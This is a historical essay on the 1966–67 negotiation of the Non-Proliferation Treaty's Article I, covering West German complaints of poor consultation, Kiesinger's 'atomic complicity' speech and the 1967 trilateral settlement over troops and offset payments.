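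Because the ban covered only national control, NATO could have jointly owned a fleet and its warheads, as long as the American president could veto a launch. The rule against increasing the number of nuclear powers also left room for a European force. If Britain gave its whole arsenal to a European body, that body would replace Britain as a nuclear power and the total would stay the same. The new body could then decide by majority vote, with West Germany among the voters. American amendments of March 1966 narrowed this a little by requiring a nuclear power that joined a shared force either to keep a veto or to contribute its whole arsenal.

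The text of December 1966 dropped both the word "national" and the rule about numbers. Nuclear powers now promised not to transfer weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", which included alliances.

| Arrangement | Draft of August 1965, as amended in March 1966 | Text of December 1966, as Washington read it |
|---|---|---|
| NATO force that owns its warheads jointly | Allowed if the United States keeps a veto | Forbidden |
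| NATO or European force that jointly owns ships and missiles, but not warheads | Allowed | Allowed if a nuclear power keeps control of the warheads |
| European force with its own warheads, without a federal European state | Allowed if a nuclear power puts in its whole arsenal | Forbidden |
| Federal European state that inherits French or British weapons | Allowed | Allowed |
| American warheads in West Germany, and NATO planning for their use | Allowed | Allowed |

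The last dispute was over what the Soviets conceded. They had attacked NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements for years, but the two sides eventually agreed that the treaty would state only what it prohibited. In *The NPT and the Origins of NATO’s Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (2017), a study for the French foreign policy institute Ifri, William Alberque argues that they chose the wording together specifically to keep those arrangements compatible with the treaty. Moscow's acceptance was never written into the text, however, and Selezneva's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025) says only that Moscow "allegedly agreed". Since 2014 Russia has maintained that the arrangements violate the treaty.

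### Why Washington gave up joint ownership

Joint ownership of warheads required a change in American law, because the Atomic Energy Act barred the government from transferring nuclear weapons to any other country. Foster, ACDA's director, went to Bonn in July 1966 and told Schröder and von Hassel that the chances of changing the law were remote. He added that he personally saw no sense in holding out for it.

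Congress was moving the other way. In January 1966 Senator John Pastore and 55 other senators introduced a resolution supporting a non-proliferation treaty, and the Senate approved it unanimously on 17 May. Rusk and McNamara both testified that the United States would keep its veto over any nuclear weapons in NATO. In July Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, pointed out to Rusk that, as a result, limiting the ban to "national control" protected arrangements that nobody in Washington still meant to make.

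The Multilateral Force had also lost its support in NATO. In December 1965 Max Frankel of the *New York Times* wrote an obituary of the force, reprinted in NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2018). He recalled that the Germans had offered to pay as large a share as the Americans, and that many of the other allies had drawn back in alarm. Its American opponents, he wrote, included the guardians of atomic secrecy in Congress and "unimpressed" officers in the Pentagon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in June 1966 that NATO had no military need for more nuclear sharing. Johnson later explained that he had backed the force partly because "I thought Congress was for it" (quoted in McDonnell, *Working with the Adversary*, 2023).

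Soviet opposition to the jointly owned force wavered more than accounts often suggest. Władysław Gomułka, the Polish leader, told his party in November 1964 that Khrushchev had thought the force might do some good by tying West Germany to the Americans and keeping it from building its own bomb. Gomułka disagreed strongly and complained that Moscow did not consult Poland about Germany. After Khrushchev fell in October 1964, his successors took the harder line their allies wanted. By mid-1966, Soviet diplomats were saying privately that they could accept the warheads already in Germany and consultation among allies, but not a jointly owned force.

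So Moscow was asking Washington to give up joint ownership of nuclear weapons, which Washington could not deliver and had mostly stopped wanting, and the loss fell on Bonn. McNamara had a substitute ready, a West German seat on the NATO planning committee that became the Nuclear Planning Group. McDonnell thinks this made the change palatable to the Germans, and Erhard and Schröder said in September 1966 that they were not pressing for joint ownership "at present". But a month later their ambassador in Washington, Heinrich Knappstein, was still warning that Bonn would not join a treaty until the alliance had found a satisfactory answer to its nuclear problems.

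### From Geneva to New York

Soviet diplomats in Geneva had said in June that their worry was German "physical access" to nuclear weapons, so Rusk first tried to reach a quick agreement by drafting a treaty that banned it. Fisher objected that allied troops already transported American warheads and attached them to their own planes and missiles, and that such a ban would invite Moscow to challenge the whole system. Foster had meanwhile assured the Geneva conference that allies could do nothing of the kind, a statement that Lambert concedes "was not accurate". Rusk's draft went no further.

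At the end of July, on Foster's instructions, Fisher gave the Soviet delegate, Ambassador Roshchin, a much simpler text, calling it a personal idea. It barred nuclear powers from transferring weapons to non-nuclear states or helping them get weapons. Roshchin replied on 8 August that it was inadequate because it still let weapons pass to an alliance or to other countries' contingents within one. When the session ended on 25 August, Fisher reported that Washington could probably get a treaty if it closed that gap.

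Foster agreed, and he wanted to tell the Germans early. On 30 August he recommended that Johnson write to Erhard that a NATO force with mixed ownership no longer looked feasible. In mid-September he advised the president to inform Erhard immediately and then write to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, to open serious negotiations. ACDA's log of its dealings with Bonn, published by the National Security Archive, lists no such letter. It records Rusk telling Erhard that his meeting with Gromyko on 24 September had brought no progress, although Gromyko had noted "a certain rapprochement" at that meeting.

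Gromyko, who was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, asked Rusk for complete discretion and mentioned that Moscow had not told its own allies about the talks. On 24 September Foster offered Roshchin a ban on transfers to non-nuclear states "indirectly through military alliances or groups of States". Roshchin wanted "to" instead of "through". Foster refused because that wording would add to the offence Bonn would take after everything Washington had told it. To spare German feelings, Leonard Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser, suggested naming no recipient at all, and the negotiators then arrived at "to any recipient whatsoever".

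The draft of 28 September banned transfers to a non-nuclear state "either individually or collectively with other members of a military alliance". Fisher defended it in Washington but lost. According to Rusk's record of his views, Johnson would not accept an obligation "to act as if there were no alliance". He also wanted to keep open future arrangements that might be needed "to restrain certain allies", presumably West Germany.

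According to McDonnell, Gromyko said on 10 October that he needed a ban on warheads for non-nuclear states, for alliances that mixed nuclear and non-nuclear states, and for alliances of non-nuclear states alone. Four days later Fisher and Rusk had a new wording for the president. It barred transfers to a non-nuclear state, directly or "by virtue of its membership in a military alliance", and barred nuclear powers from relinquishing control of their weapons. NATO members could still jointly own ships and missiles, but not warheads.

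### Rusk's decision of 18 October

On 18 October Rusk decided to show this wording to the Soviets before the Germans or any other NATO ally, according to a memorandum of 1 March 1967 by G. W. Moser. Moser, an ACDA official helping to prepare an answer to Kiesinger's charge of complicity, called this "the key tactical decision".

Rusk saw no use in stirring up the allies until Washington was sure that the Soviets were serious. He also reasoned that anything he agreed with the Soviets would not be binding, because it would still be subject to consultation with the allies. He authorised Harlan Cleveland, the American ambassador to NATO, to tell its council that the United States would neither transfer nuclear weapons to non-nuclear countries, directly or indirectly, nor give up control of them. Rusk thought this would forewarn the Germans.

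The worry about stirring up the allies made sense in October. Gromyko had just rejected one American formula, and Washington had just rejected its own negotiators' draft. Two years earlier, objections from Bonn and Rome had blocked an American plan for non-nuclear allies to renounce the bomb by declaration. Selezneva adds that Washington had to bargain with both Moscow and its own allies, while the Soviets were much less constrained. A quarrel with Bonn over a text that Moscow then turned down would have done considerable damage for no gain. The argument weakened on 17 November, when Roshchin handed Foster a complete draft treaty, which was strong evidence that the Soviets were serious. Yet Rusk waited until 1 December to tell Foster that it was time to talk to the allies.

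Rusk's point about consultation was formally correct but much weaker in practice. He took it seriously, and told Fisher on 9 November that "this whole operation has to be renounceable by us if need be". But once Washington and Moscow had argued for weeks over a preposition, Bonn had to persuade both of them to get a change, and Moscow regarded West Germany as the problem.

### What Bonn heard

Johnson and Rusk then left on a long trip to Asia, and ACDA had to wait until 9 November for permission to go ahead. The table shows the talks with Moscow alongside every contact with the Germans recorded in the log, from Rusk's decision to the day Brandt received the text.

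| 1966 | Washington and Moscow | What the Germans heard |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October | Rusk decides to go to Moscow first | |
| 19 October | | Foster privately briefs von Braun, a West German diplomat at the United Nations, on the Soviet talks, before he briefs other NATO delegations. An ACDA officer and Alexy, a secretary at the embassy in Washington, discuss a Dutch amendment to the old American draft |
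| 20 October | | Nicholas Katzenbach, standing in for Rusk, tells Knappstein that nothing is new since Gromyko saw Johnson |
| 21 October | | A State Department officer and an embassy counsellor, Berndt von Staden, discuss a Soviet resolution at the United Nations |
| 26 October | | Knappstein sees the acting secretary about the treaty. Foster and Schnippenkoetter, Bonn's disarmament commissioner, discuss joint ownership of warheads |
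| 28 October | | An American diplomat in Bonn discusses the treaty and the Multilateral Force with Karl Carstens, a senior official |
| 10 November | Foster gives Roshchin the new Article I | |
| 17 November | Roshchin gives Foster a complete draft treaty | |
| 18 November | Gromyko criticises the American wording to the chargé in Moscow | An ACDA official tells Alexy that there have been more talks but "no new developments" |
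| 25 November | The Soviets offer two versions of Article I | |
| 30 November | | An ACDA officer tells Alexy that a press report of a new Anglo-American draft has no substance |
| 1 December | Rusk tells Foster to start consulting allies | An American official replies orally to a German note on proliferation |
| Early December | Roshchin chooses one version of Article I (5 December) | An ACDA officer and Alexy discuss the state of talks on Article I |
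| 7 December | | Katzenbach and Knappstein discuss consultation with allies and changes in the draft language |
| 14 December | Foster and Roshchin hold their last meeting of the round | Rusk and Brandt discuss the European option at a NATO meeting in Paris |
| 17 December | | McGhee and Strauss discuss the Multilateral Force and a European force |
| 20 December | | McGhee gives Brandt the language of Article I |

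Katzenbach's answers to Knappstein in October were guarded but not false. Knappstein asked whether the old American draft was still valid and how far Washington would go on concessions. Katzenbach said that the United States still supported the draft but had not ruled out other language. He also said that Congress had no thought of changing the limits set by American law, and a careful listener could have concluded that joint ownership was finished. He did not say that Rusk had a replacement text and had decided who would see it first.

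The answer of 18 November is much harder to defend. Foster had given the Soviets a new Article I eight days earlier, and a full Soviet draft treaty had arrived the day before. The official who spoke to Alexy may not have known, since the cables about these meetings were marked "Nodis" (no distribution), which limited them to a handful of readers. The denial of 30 November was accurate about the British, but the Americans were writing a new draft with the Soviets.

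The log records no contact with the Germans between 28 October and 18 November. The change of chancellor in Bonn may partly explain this, since talking to an outgoing government would have been awkward. But Moser did not give this as a reason, and the embassy in Washington was open throughout.

By then the negotiators were deciding matters that directly concerned West Germany. One of the two Soviet versions of 25 November forbade nuclear powers to "relinquish" control of their weapons, and the other forbade them to transfer control. Foster thought "relinquish" might better protect West Germany's right to veto the use of nuclear weapons stationed on its soil. Washington was about to accept that version when Roshchin said on 5 December that Moscow preferred the other. Foster recommended accepting Moscow's preference and proposed to protect the German veto by telling the Soviets orally how the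 Americans read the text. In January Knappstein reported that the Soviet embassy in Bonn was disputing this veto.

Brandt had been foreign minister for about two weeks when he saw the text. The log dates his receipt of it to 20 December, but Lambert's history shows that Rusk had already given Article I to him and to the British, Canadian, French and Italian foreign ministers at the NATO meeting of 12 to 14 December. Some accounts put Bonn's receipt of the text on 16 December. Bonn waited eight or nine weeks after Rusk's decision to see the text, and Moscow had the American wording for about five of those weeks. Brandt told Rusk to forget the European clause and said he had no objection himself, but he was not sure he could carry the cabinet.

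McGhee's instructions for 20 December were to consult "without pre-commitment". He was to explain that the draft left existing arrangements, NATO planning and a future European federation untouched, and that a ban on transfers to any recipient did not single out West Germany. According to the U.S. Department of State's *German Concern Over Draft NPT Text* (1966), Knappstein told Rusk on 29 December that Bonn's lawyers still feared the treaty would close most of the options for taking part in nuclear defence, perhaps even the planning committee. He asked for a meeting of experts and for the complete text, particularly Article II. Bonn had received the nuclear powers' pledge but apparently not Article II, which contained the pledge it would have to make itself.

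The Soviets had also already adjusted the pledge by non-nuclear states. The American draft of November had these states promising not to "accept" the transfer of weapons, but Roland Timerbaev of the Soviet delegation preferred "receive", the word used in the treaty.

Rusk welcomed the meeting of experts and told Knappstein that these talks were consultation "prior to any agreement with the Soviet Union". This was true, since neither government had formally committed itself. But Foster and Roshchin had tentatively agreed on nearly everything except inspection, and when Knappstein asked in January about changing the language, Foster told him it would be difficult. Consultation with the allies went on for more than a year, but Article I of the treaty that opened for signature in July 1968 is the Soviet version of 25 November 1966 with "explosive devices" in place of "explosives". Foster and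 Roshchin had made that change by 1 December, before any ally had seen the text.

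## What did Kiesinger mean by "atomic complicity", and was he right?

On 27 February 1967, some ten weeks after Rusk had given Brandt the text of Article I, Kiesinger spoke to an association of publishers and journalists from his own party. According to *Nuclear Treaty* (1967), an agency report from Bonn in the *Press*, he complained that the United States was telling his government too little about the treaty it was negotiating with the Soviet Union, and he looked on relations with Washington "with great worry". According to Kuentzel, he also criticised the hollowing out of NATO and accused Washington and Moscow of *atomares Komplizentum*, or atomic complicity, words that made the speech notorious. Kiesinger later said he had done so "very deliberately".

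Kiesinger's word, *Komplizentum*, means the relationship between accomplices, and it is as accusing in German as "complicity" is in English. Washington would hardly have objected if he had spoken of cooperation or a common interest. Instead he used a word for partners in an offence to describe the United States' relationship with the Soviet Union, the power it was supposed to protect West Germany from.

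Kiesinger complained in the speech that Bonn received too little information, that the two superpowers had a common interest in binding everyone else, and that NATO was losing its purpose. The first complaint is a question of fact, and American records largely settle it. The other two are harder to test because they concern motives and the future, and both could be fair even if Washington had told Bonn everything.

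### The uproar of February 1967

The Grand Coalition had come into office hoping to shed West Germany's reputation as an obstacle to better East-West relations, but the treaty spoiled that hope within weeks. In late January two American strategists, Thomas Schelling and Hans Speier, tried to play the treaty down at a defence conference in Munich, but the sixty or so participants kept returning to it. Schnippenkoetter, Bonn's disarmament commissioner, accused the superpowers of wresting nuclear protection from the states that felt they needed it most. Even Helmut Schmidt, who led the Social Democrats in parliament, would consider signing only if the other holdouts also thought it wise.

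Politicians then compared the treaty to harsh measures that foreigners had imposed on Germany or planned for it. Strauss called it a new Versailles "of cosmic dimensions", after the 1919 peace treaty that most Germans had regarded as a dictated humiliation. Adenauer, by then 91, called it "a Morgenthau Plan squared", after the 1944 proposal by Henry Morgenthau, the American Treasury secretary, to strip Germany of its heavy industry. On a visit to Franco's Spain, Adenauer added that he hoped West Germany would not sign its own death warrant. Fritz Berg, the president of the main industrial federation, claimed that unless the treaty changed, one could calculate when the country would sink to the level of an agrarian state.

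The mass-circulation newspaper *Bild* ran headlines such as "The diktat of the atomic giants" and "German industry on the chain". On 20 February, the day before the Geneva disarmament conference reopened, it wrote that Moscow and Washington gave the orders and the others had to follow. Sebastian Haffner, one of the few journalists to object, wrote that the campaign reminded him of how Goebbels had organised such campaigns. Kiesinger's audience on 27 February, some of whom had probably published such claims, had thus been reading for weeks that the two superpowers were jointly in command.

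Kuentzel traces much of the anger to the memory of Potsdam, where the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain decided in 1945 how to treat defeated Germany, with no German present. In 1953 Adenauer had summed up Potsdam as "let us agree among ourselves at Germany's expense". The shock was also greater because few people in Bonn had followed the talks, while a small group of diplomats in Geneva had seen how far the superpowers had moved towards each other. The parties were now arguing in public about questions the diplomats had largely finished debating.

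Strauss had already put two of Kiesinger's three complaints to him in writing. In *Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger* (1967), dated 15 February, he wrote that the treaty would degrade Germany to the divided object of "a super-cartel of the world powers" and destroy what was left of the alliance spirit in NATO. Kiesinger's "complicity" was, if anything, the milder term. Strauss also refused to sign under "the pressure of the American blackmail". He described warnings that refusal would isolate West Germany and a threat the United States was "allegedly" making to cut off enriched nuclear fuel. He did not mention American troops.

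American concessions did little to calm Strauss. Brandt had won several during his visit to the United States from 7 to 11 February. The Americans agreed to tell Moscow how they interpreted the treaty, which would give their interpretations more legal weight. They accepted that a united Europe would inherit whatever weapons its members had. They also promised a disarmament clause in the preamble and said that the treaty would not impair the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Strauss suspected that Brandt had hinted at a German signature in return. After Brandt came home, Strauss threatened to break up the coalition if Bonn joined the treaty. Brandt then raised objections to the inspection plans that he had not mentioned in Washington.

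The nuclear industry, whose interests the campaign claimed to defend, took little part in it. Its trade journal *atomwirtschaft* complained of "hysteria" and said West Germany should welcome any step that hindered the spread of nuclear weapons. The German Atomic Forum, the industry's association, first criticized the treaty on 27 February, the day of Kiesinger's speech, and did so at the urgent request of the science minister, Gerhard Stoltenberg.

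On the same day, Kiesinger said that the campaign had been too loud but had helped Bonn's negotiating position. Günter Diehl, who later headed the government's press office, told Kuentzel in 1990 that the chancellor had welcomed some resistance from Strauss because it let him tell the nuclear powers that the treaty would never find a broad majority without concessions. Diehl was recalling events from 23 years earlier, but Kiesinger's own remark is consistent with his account. Johnson had used Senator Mansfield's resolution on troop cuts in much the same way a few months before. Because Kiesinger was also bargaining, the speech is harder to read as a plain statement of what he believed.

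The campaign lost Bonn support abroad. Even the French showed no sympathy for the outcry, and other non-nuclear states that shared some of Bonn's objections began to distance themselves from West Germany whenever they raised those objections. Kiesinger asked Adenauer to hold back and also talked to Strauss. The loudest critics then stopped the campaign and left the matter to the negotiators.

### Washington's answer

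The *New York Times*, quoted by Kuentzel, reported in late April that the remark had enraged Johnson when he heard it and long afterwards. His officials hurried to deny the accusation and then to soothe the Germans. Foster toured western Europe, the United States had the Geneva conference adjourned so that the allies could go on talking, and Vice President Hubert Humphrey went to Bonn. In *Humphrey nach Bonn*, published in the weekly *Die Zeit*, R. S. (1967) wrote that Washington had apparently long failed to take seriously Bonn's worry about growing American contacts with Moscow.

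Kiesinger shifted most of the blame from Johnson to the Soviets when he spoke to Humphrey, as a chancellor would with Johnson's vice president. The Wilson Center's *US Embassy Bonn Telegram 11806 to State Department, 'Vice President's Visit III'* (1967) records him calling the treaty a "serious problem" but disagreeing with conservatives who thought it politically unacceptable. The problem, he said, was the Soviet Union, which had slandered and threatened West Germany for years without any reason. He was not withdrawing the February charge, because if Moscow was the threat, an American partnership with Moscow on nuclear weapons was alarming whatever the treaty contained.

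Inside ACDA, Moser drafted his reply to the accusation on 1 March, two days after the speech. He thought that consultation with the Germans had been good on the whole until the autumn of 1966, and that it had been continuous and as complete as circumstances allowed since they received the new Article I. He conceded that if Kiesinger could sustain any charge of poor information, it had to rest on Rusk's decision in October to show the new wording to Moscow first. Moser recommended that the administration explain that decision and defend it with the reasons Rusk had given at the time.

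Moser's explanation for the earlier good record is more damaging than his concession. He wrote that consultation had gone well "perhaps because we stood foursquare with them" on the Multilateral Force. In other words, the Americans had talked freely to the Germans while the two governments agreed, and had stopped when they had unwelcome news. Moser also complained that Washington was now "victimized" by its own past support for German interests. He had a point, since the Germans would have felt less betrayed if the Americans had not defended the joint fleet to them for so long.

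### The Bundestag debate of 27 April

The West German parliament debated the treaty exactly two months after the speech, and one day after Kiesinger argued about it with Johnson. The two governing parties had asked their own government seven questions, and the opposition Free Democrats had proposed a motion on nuclear arms. The stenographic record is the Deutscher Bundestag's *106. Sitzung* (1967).

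Brandt answered for the government and described the events of the previous autumn without reproach. He said that American and Soviet representatives had reached a non-binding understanding on certain formulations during the United Nations session, and that Rusk had informed Bonn of it in mid-December. He added that the text had proved to need changes and to be open to them, and that the Americans had shown a great deal of understanding for German concerns in the talks since then. On 28 January, a month before Kiesinger's speech, he had likewise told German journalists that the United States had kept Bonn adequately informed.

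Brandt nevertheless drew the same dividing line as Kiesinger. He said that the countries with civilian nuclear industries were "the real counterpart" of the nuclear-weapon powers on this subject, whatever alliances they belonged to. He argued that giving up the bomb was a service to the world and deserved something in return. The nuclear powers, he said, should stop developing ever more dangerous weapons, freeze and then reduce their stocks, stop producing fissile material for military use and agree to a complete test ban. Bonn had made a similar case in a memorandum of 7 April, which it sent to the members of the Geneva conference, France, the Vatican and the United Nations.

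He could also report progress on the fears that had driven the February campaign. The American government had confirmed in writing that the treaty would not affect its agreement to supply Euratom with nuclear fuel, which removed the threat Strauss had heard about. But some of the industrial fears had a real cause. Brandt said that foreign firms, particularly those of one country he did not name, had been telling German companies' customers that the treaty would stop the Germans from supplying fuel for the reactors they sold. He called the claim false and the firms' methods "shirt-sleeved", meaning rough.

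Birrenbach, speaking for the Christian Democrats, came closest to repeating the charge of complicity. He said the treaty gave groups of powers a basis for "parallel interests" that cut across the alliances. The United States and the Soviet Union were still adversaries, but their relationship was becoming cooperative in this narrow but important field. This raised the question of whether the alliance or coexistence with Moscow came first, a problem Birrenbach noted Foster himself had discussed in *Foreign Affairs*.

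Kiesinger spoke only once, at the end, because a Free Democrat asked about an article that Schröder, now defence minister, had published that day. Schröder had written that the armed forces needed a nuclear component "in the known form", and the opposition asked whether this was consistent with Brandt's promise that Bonn sought no nuclear weapons of its own. Kiesinger replied that he would not analyse his minister's language and that the government's position had not changed. He said nothing about complicity. The United States hoped to present a joint draft with the Soviet Union in Geneva on 9 May, and Bonn still wanted changes to it, so he had little to gain by provoking Johnson again.

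### Was Bonn told too little?

The complaint was wrong as a description of February 1967. The log that accompanies Moser's memorandum has about a hundred entries between January 1965 and 22 February 1967, and a quarter of them fall in the last six weeks. On 3 February Knappstein handed Rusk a note thanking him for detailed information about the talks with the Soviets and for extensive answers to German questions. On 22 February, five days before the speech, McGhee visited Kiesinger himself and left him a copy of the treaty's preamble and a draft summary of American interpretations.

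German diplomats who took part remembered the same thing. Kuentzel interviewed Berndt von Staden, the embassy counsellor who carried Bonn's questions to ACDA in almost daily sessions. Von Staden recalled the meetings as friendly, and said that Fisher once asked him to pause for a few days because answering his questions had brought the agency's staff to a standstill. Kuentzel is a severe critic of Bonn's nuclear policy, but he spoke to officials on both sides and concludes that the German government had no grounds at this stage to complain that it was poorly informed.

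Kiesinger's complaint was justified for the previous autumn, when contacts with the Germans almost ceased in November while Washington and Moscow exchanged drafts. Contacts had been frequent in October, the month of Rusk's decision, so the number of meetings proves little. The log, which ACDA compiled to rebut Kiesinger, lists the meetings and their subjects but seldom shows how frank the discussions were.

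Kiesinger later shifted his complaint from the amount of information to what he called the quality of consultation. In April, Johnson took this as an insult to his advisers. In July, Kiesinger told his party's executive that he had instead meant that the two governments should not quarrel constantly over single points, and that he needed to know what the Americans wanted in the world so that he could tell them what he thought of it. This is a better argument than the one he made in February, and the log is not evidence against it. By the time the Germans were receiving daily answers, they could learn what Article I meant and obtain assurances about it, but they could no longer help choose its wording.

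### Did Washington and Moscow combine against the rest?

The two governments had a common interest and had pursued it in secret. The treaty they were drafting also treated them much better than everyone else, since it put no limits on their arsenals and exempted them from inspection. Birrenbach objected that it would permanently restrict nuclear weapons to the few countries that already had them, with nothing in return.

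The word "complicity" also implies an offence, and this part of Kiesinger's charge was weaker. In November 1965 the United Nations General Assembly had called for such a treaty almost unanimously, as Brandt reminded the Bundestag. He said that other countries with civilian nuclear industries were willing in principle to join, because they feared that even one more nuclear power would set off a chain reaction. They objected to the terms. The 1965 resolution had put more emphasis than earlier ones on what the nuclear powers owed in return, but the superpowers were offering little beyond statements of intent in the preamble. Kiesinger could fairly have accused them of taking up only the half of the resolution that suited them.

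The Americans and Soviets also wanted different things from West Germany. Moscow sent Bonn a hostile note in January 1967, and Brandt complained in April that its attitude was almost purely polemical. The Americans spent those months collecting German objections, writing interpretations that protected NATO's existing arrangements, and promising to present these to the Soviets. The two powers also differed on inspection. The Soviet Union refused to allow inspectors on its own soil, while Brandt thought the United States and Britain might open their civilian plants to them. Washington was negotiating the treaty with Moscow, but it was also representing Bonn's interests in the talks, which weakens the charge of complicity.

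Kiesinger was therefore right that the superpowers shared an interest that cut across the alliances, as Birrenbach and Brandt both said in more careful language. But he was wrong to suggest that only the superpowers had this interest, or that they had joined forces to hurt West Germany. Binding Germany was a large part of the treaty's purpose for the Soviets. The Americans saw it as one of the treaty's effects and worked to soften it, though only after agreeing the central article without Bonn's knowledge.

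### Was NATO losing its purpose?

The most legalistic complaint about NATO that winter came on 11 February, when an article in the newspaper *Die Welt* argued that the non-proliferation treaty flagrantly violated the North Atlantic Treaty. Kuentzel thinks Schnippenkoetter probably wrote it. R. S. reported a broader fear that the non-proliferation treaty, the planned talks on missile defences and perhaps further agreements might mark a turning point, after which West Germany and its neighbours would matter less in American thinking.

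The treaty was not weakening NATO as a military alliance in the spring of 1967. American warheads stayed in West Germany, and Brandt told parliament that, on the assurances he had received, the treaty would neither prevent nor hamper the alliance's nuclear arrangements. West Germany had gained influence over those arrangements through its seat on the Nuclear Planning Group. At the group's first meeting, on 6 and 7 April, the Germans raised the question of what say countries should have over nuclear weapons stationed on their soil, which they had never before had a regular forum to ask.

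Birrenbach was right that the American guarantee was losing credibility, but the treaty had not caused this. When a Free Democrat asked whether he therefore wanted to build German bombs, he answered that less safe did not mean unsafe. He argued that permanently renouncing nuclear weapons would also make a country permanently dependent on its protector. He also disliked the treaty's universal form, because it made the Soviet Union a guarantor of the western European order that Soviet policy aimed to undermine.

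Kiesinger believed that one purpose of the alliance was to end Germany's division. He told his party's executive in July that the Americans wanted to keep things as they were between themselves and the Soviet Union, whether or not they said so openly. He refused to support a relaxation of tension that postponed the German question. *Die Außenpolitik der Großen Koalition unter dem Druck der innenpolitischen Ereignisse*, a history of his government's foreign policy, attributes his dislike of the treaty partly to a related concern, that it threatened the prospect of a united Europe of free and equal nations, which he regarded as the precondition for German reunification.

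In this political sense the complaint had some substance. A United States that wanted settled relations with Moscow would not risk much to change borders in central Europe, and the treaty was good evidence of its priorities. But Washington would have wanted calm even without the treaty, partly because of the war in Vietnam. The alliance could also go on defending West Germany while doing little to reunite it. That defense depended mainly on the American soldiers stationed there, and in February 1967 the two governments had still not agreed how many would stay or who would pay for them.

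## How was the dispute over troops and money settled in 1967?

On 11 October 1966, two weeks after Erhard flew home from Washington, Johnson announced that the United States, Britain and West Germany would carry out "a searching reappraisal of the threat to security" in central Europe. They would work out how many soldiers they needed there, now that armies could move faster, and how to share the cost. They would also examine how the troops affected the American and British balances of payments, and how any remedy would affect the German budget, which Erhard had complained about in September without success. Zimmermann's *The Trilateral Negotiations of 1966-1967* (2013) describes the programme as a fundamental review of the Atlantic security system and its economic foundations, with both NATO's survival and the dollar's link to gold at stake.

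### What the three governments wanted

Johnson chose John J. McCloy, a former American high commissioner in Germany, to lead the American delegation. George Thomson, a minister in Wilson's government, led the British one. Georg Ferdinand Duckwitz, a senior diplomat, negotiated for West Germany's Grand Coalition after it took office in December 1966.

The British were in the greatest hurry to settle. After a run on the pound in July 1966, Wilson's government promised to cut overseas defence spending by £100 million, and the British Army of the Rhine, its force in West Germany, was the likeliest source of savings. According to the U.S. State Department's summary of its records on western Europe, Britain meant to withdraw soldiers unless West Germany agreed to offset their cost.

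Britain's threat to withdraw troops worried Washington more than the size of the British force would suggest. France had taken its forces out of NATO's integrated command in March 1966, though about 76,000 French servicemen stayed in West Germany on French terms. If the British had then gone home to save money, a second major ally would have loosened its commitment within a year or so, and Johnson expected Americans to demand that their own troops come home too.

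Until August 1966 the American position, as Bator summed it up for Johnson, was to tell the British not to cut their forces in West Germany and to wish them luck with the Germans. Bator proposed sending two senior officials to London to argue against hasty cuts, perhaps with an offer to buy a few more British weapons and spend a little more on American forces in Britain. The United States, which was also asking the West Germans to pay for American troops in their country, promised to buy another $35 million of British arms that year to head off an immediate cut, according to the Press' *N.A.T.O. Troop Strength Talks* (1967). McCloy then persuaded the British to put off any withdrawal for six months.

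Bonn wanted all the troops to stay but could not pay for them in the way Washington preferred. McCloy met heavy resistance to a full offset, first in Bonn and then in Washington. The Germans still refused to cover the whole cost when the talks broke off at the end of 1966. Johnson told McCloy to resume the talks in March 1967.

### How many divisions should come home?

The Americans also had to settle an argument among themselves. On 27 February 1967, the day of Kiesinger's "complicity" speech, the *Press* reported that Johnson had just discussed the 225,000-man army in Europe with Rusk and McNamara, and that officials would say little about their conclusions.

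McNamara, still confident that troops could return quickly in a crisis, wanted to withdraw two divisions and personally favoured an even larger cut. McCloy strongly opposed significant reductions. He also rejected the principle behind the offset policy, that German payments should determine the number of American troops, even though his job was to obtain those payments. Schwartz quotes Bator's warning to Johnson that the decision would "cast a very long shadow" on relations with Germany and Europe and affect politics at home.

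Johnson first dealt with the congressional leaders at a breakfast where he took a line he called "more arbitrary than I like". He then told McCloy to press his German friends to be realistic. Johnson had grown up among the German-descended families of Fredericksburg, Texas, whom he called great people but "as stingy as Hell". He wanted Bonn to contribute some money for the British as well as for the Americans, and he feared that without a German offer he would have to cut two divisions.

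McCloy told Johnson that he was "on the verge of the collapse of the Alliance". Johnson said he knew it. "I'll try to hold this Alliance together longer than anybody else will," he said, but the Germans had to "put something in the family pot".

Johnson was thus threatening Bonn with the outcome McNamara preferred. The threat was milder than the "no weapons offset/no troops" policy of 1966, because Johnson asked for money in some form and did not insist on orders for American arms. But troop levels still depended on payment, and McCloy had to take Bonn a message whose reasoning he thought was wrong.

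### Asking Bonn for several things at once

By the spring of 1967 Washington wanted West Germany to pay for the troops, accept that some of them would leave, sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and help reform the international monetary system. Bator was the adviser best placed to see the combined effect of these demands, since he handled both European policy and international economics for Johnson.

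His memorandum of August 1966 had already raised the troops, the money and the treaty with the president. He treated the troops and the money as a single problem and devoted nearly the whole paper to it. The treaty came up only through Erhard's request for a pledge on a joint nuclear force.

Bator warned that hard pressure might topple Erhard. He argued that Washington could get cheaper deployments and adequate protection for the dollar if it took the time to act "by consensus rather than fiat". Otherwise, he foresaw a hostile France, a bankrupt Britain and an "alienated and deeply neurotic Germany" within a couple of years. The argument would be even stronger if it included the treaty, but in this memorandum Bator applied it only to troops and money.

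Schwartz reports that Bator did expect American concessions to the Germans in the trilateral offset talks to help win their support in the negotiations on international money, where Johnson wanted a new reserve asset that central banks could use alongside gold and dollars. In September 1967 the Group of Ten, the main financial powers, agreed on what became the Special Drawing Rights of the International Monetary Fund. How far the offset settlement helped is hard to tell, but Bator was willing to put such a bargain in writing.

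### The settlement of April 1967

The three governments recorded their agreement in a Trilateral Minute of 28 April 1967. Its main terms, together with the German financial undertakings that accompanied it, were these:

| Government | What it undertook |
|---|---|
| United States | To move one division and 96 aircraft home, while keeping them committed to NATO and returning them "whenever the situation requires"; to spend more in Britain |
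| Britain | To withdraw about 6,000 soldiers and leave the rest in West Germany |
| West Germany | To buy and hold $500 million of medium-term US government securities; to state publicly that it would refrain from buying American gold; to offset 90 per cent of the foreign exchange cost of the British force, with help from the extra American spending |

The United States withdrew about 35,000 soldiers, roughly a seventh of its 250,000 servicemen in West Germany. If the foreign exchange cost fell in proportion, it would save around $120 million a year. McNamara had wanted to withdraw two divisions and McCloy had wanted to keep the force nearly intact, so withdrawing one division was halfway between their positions.

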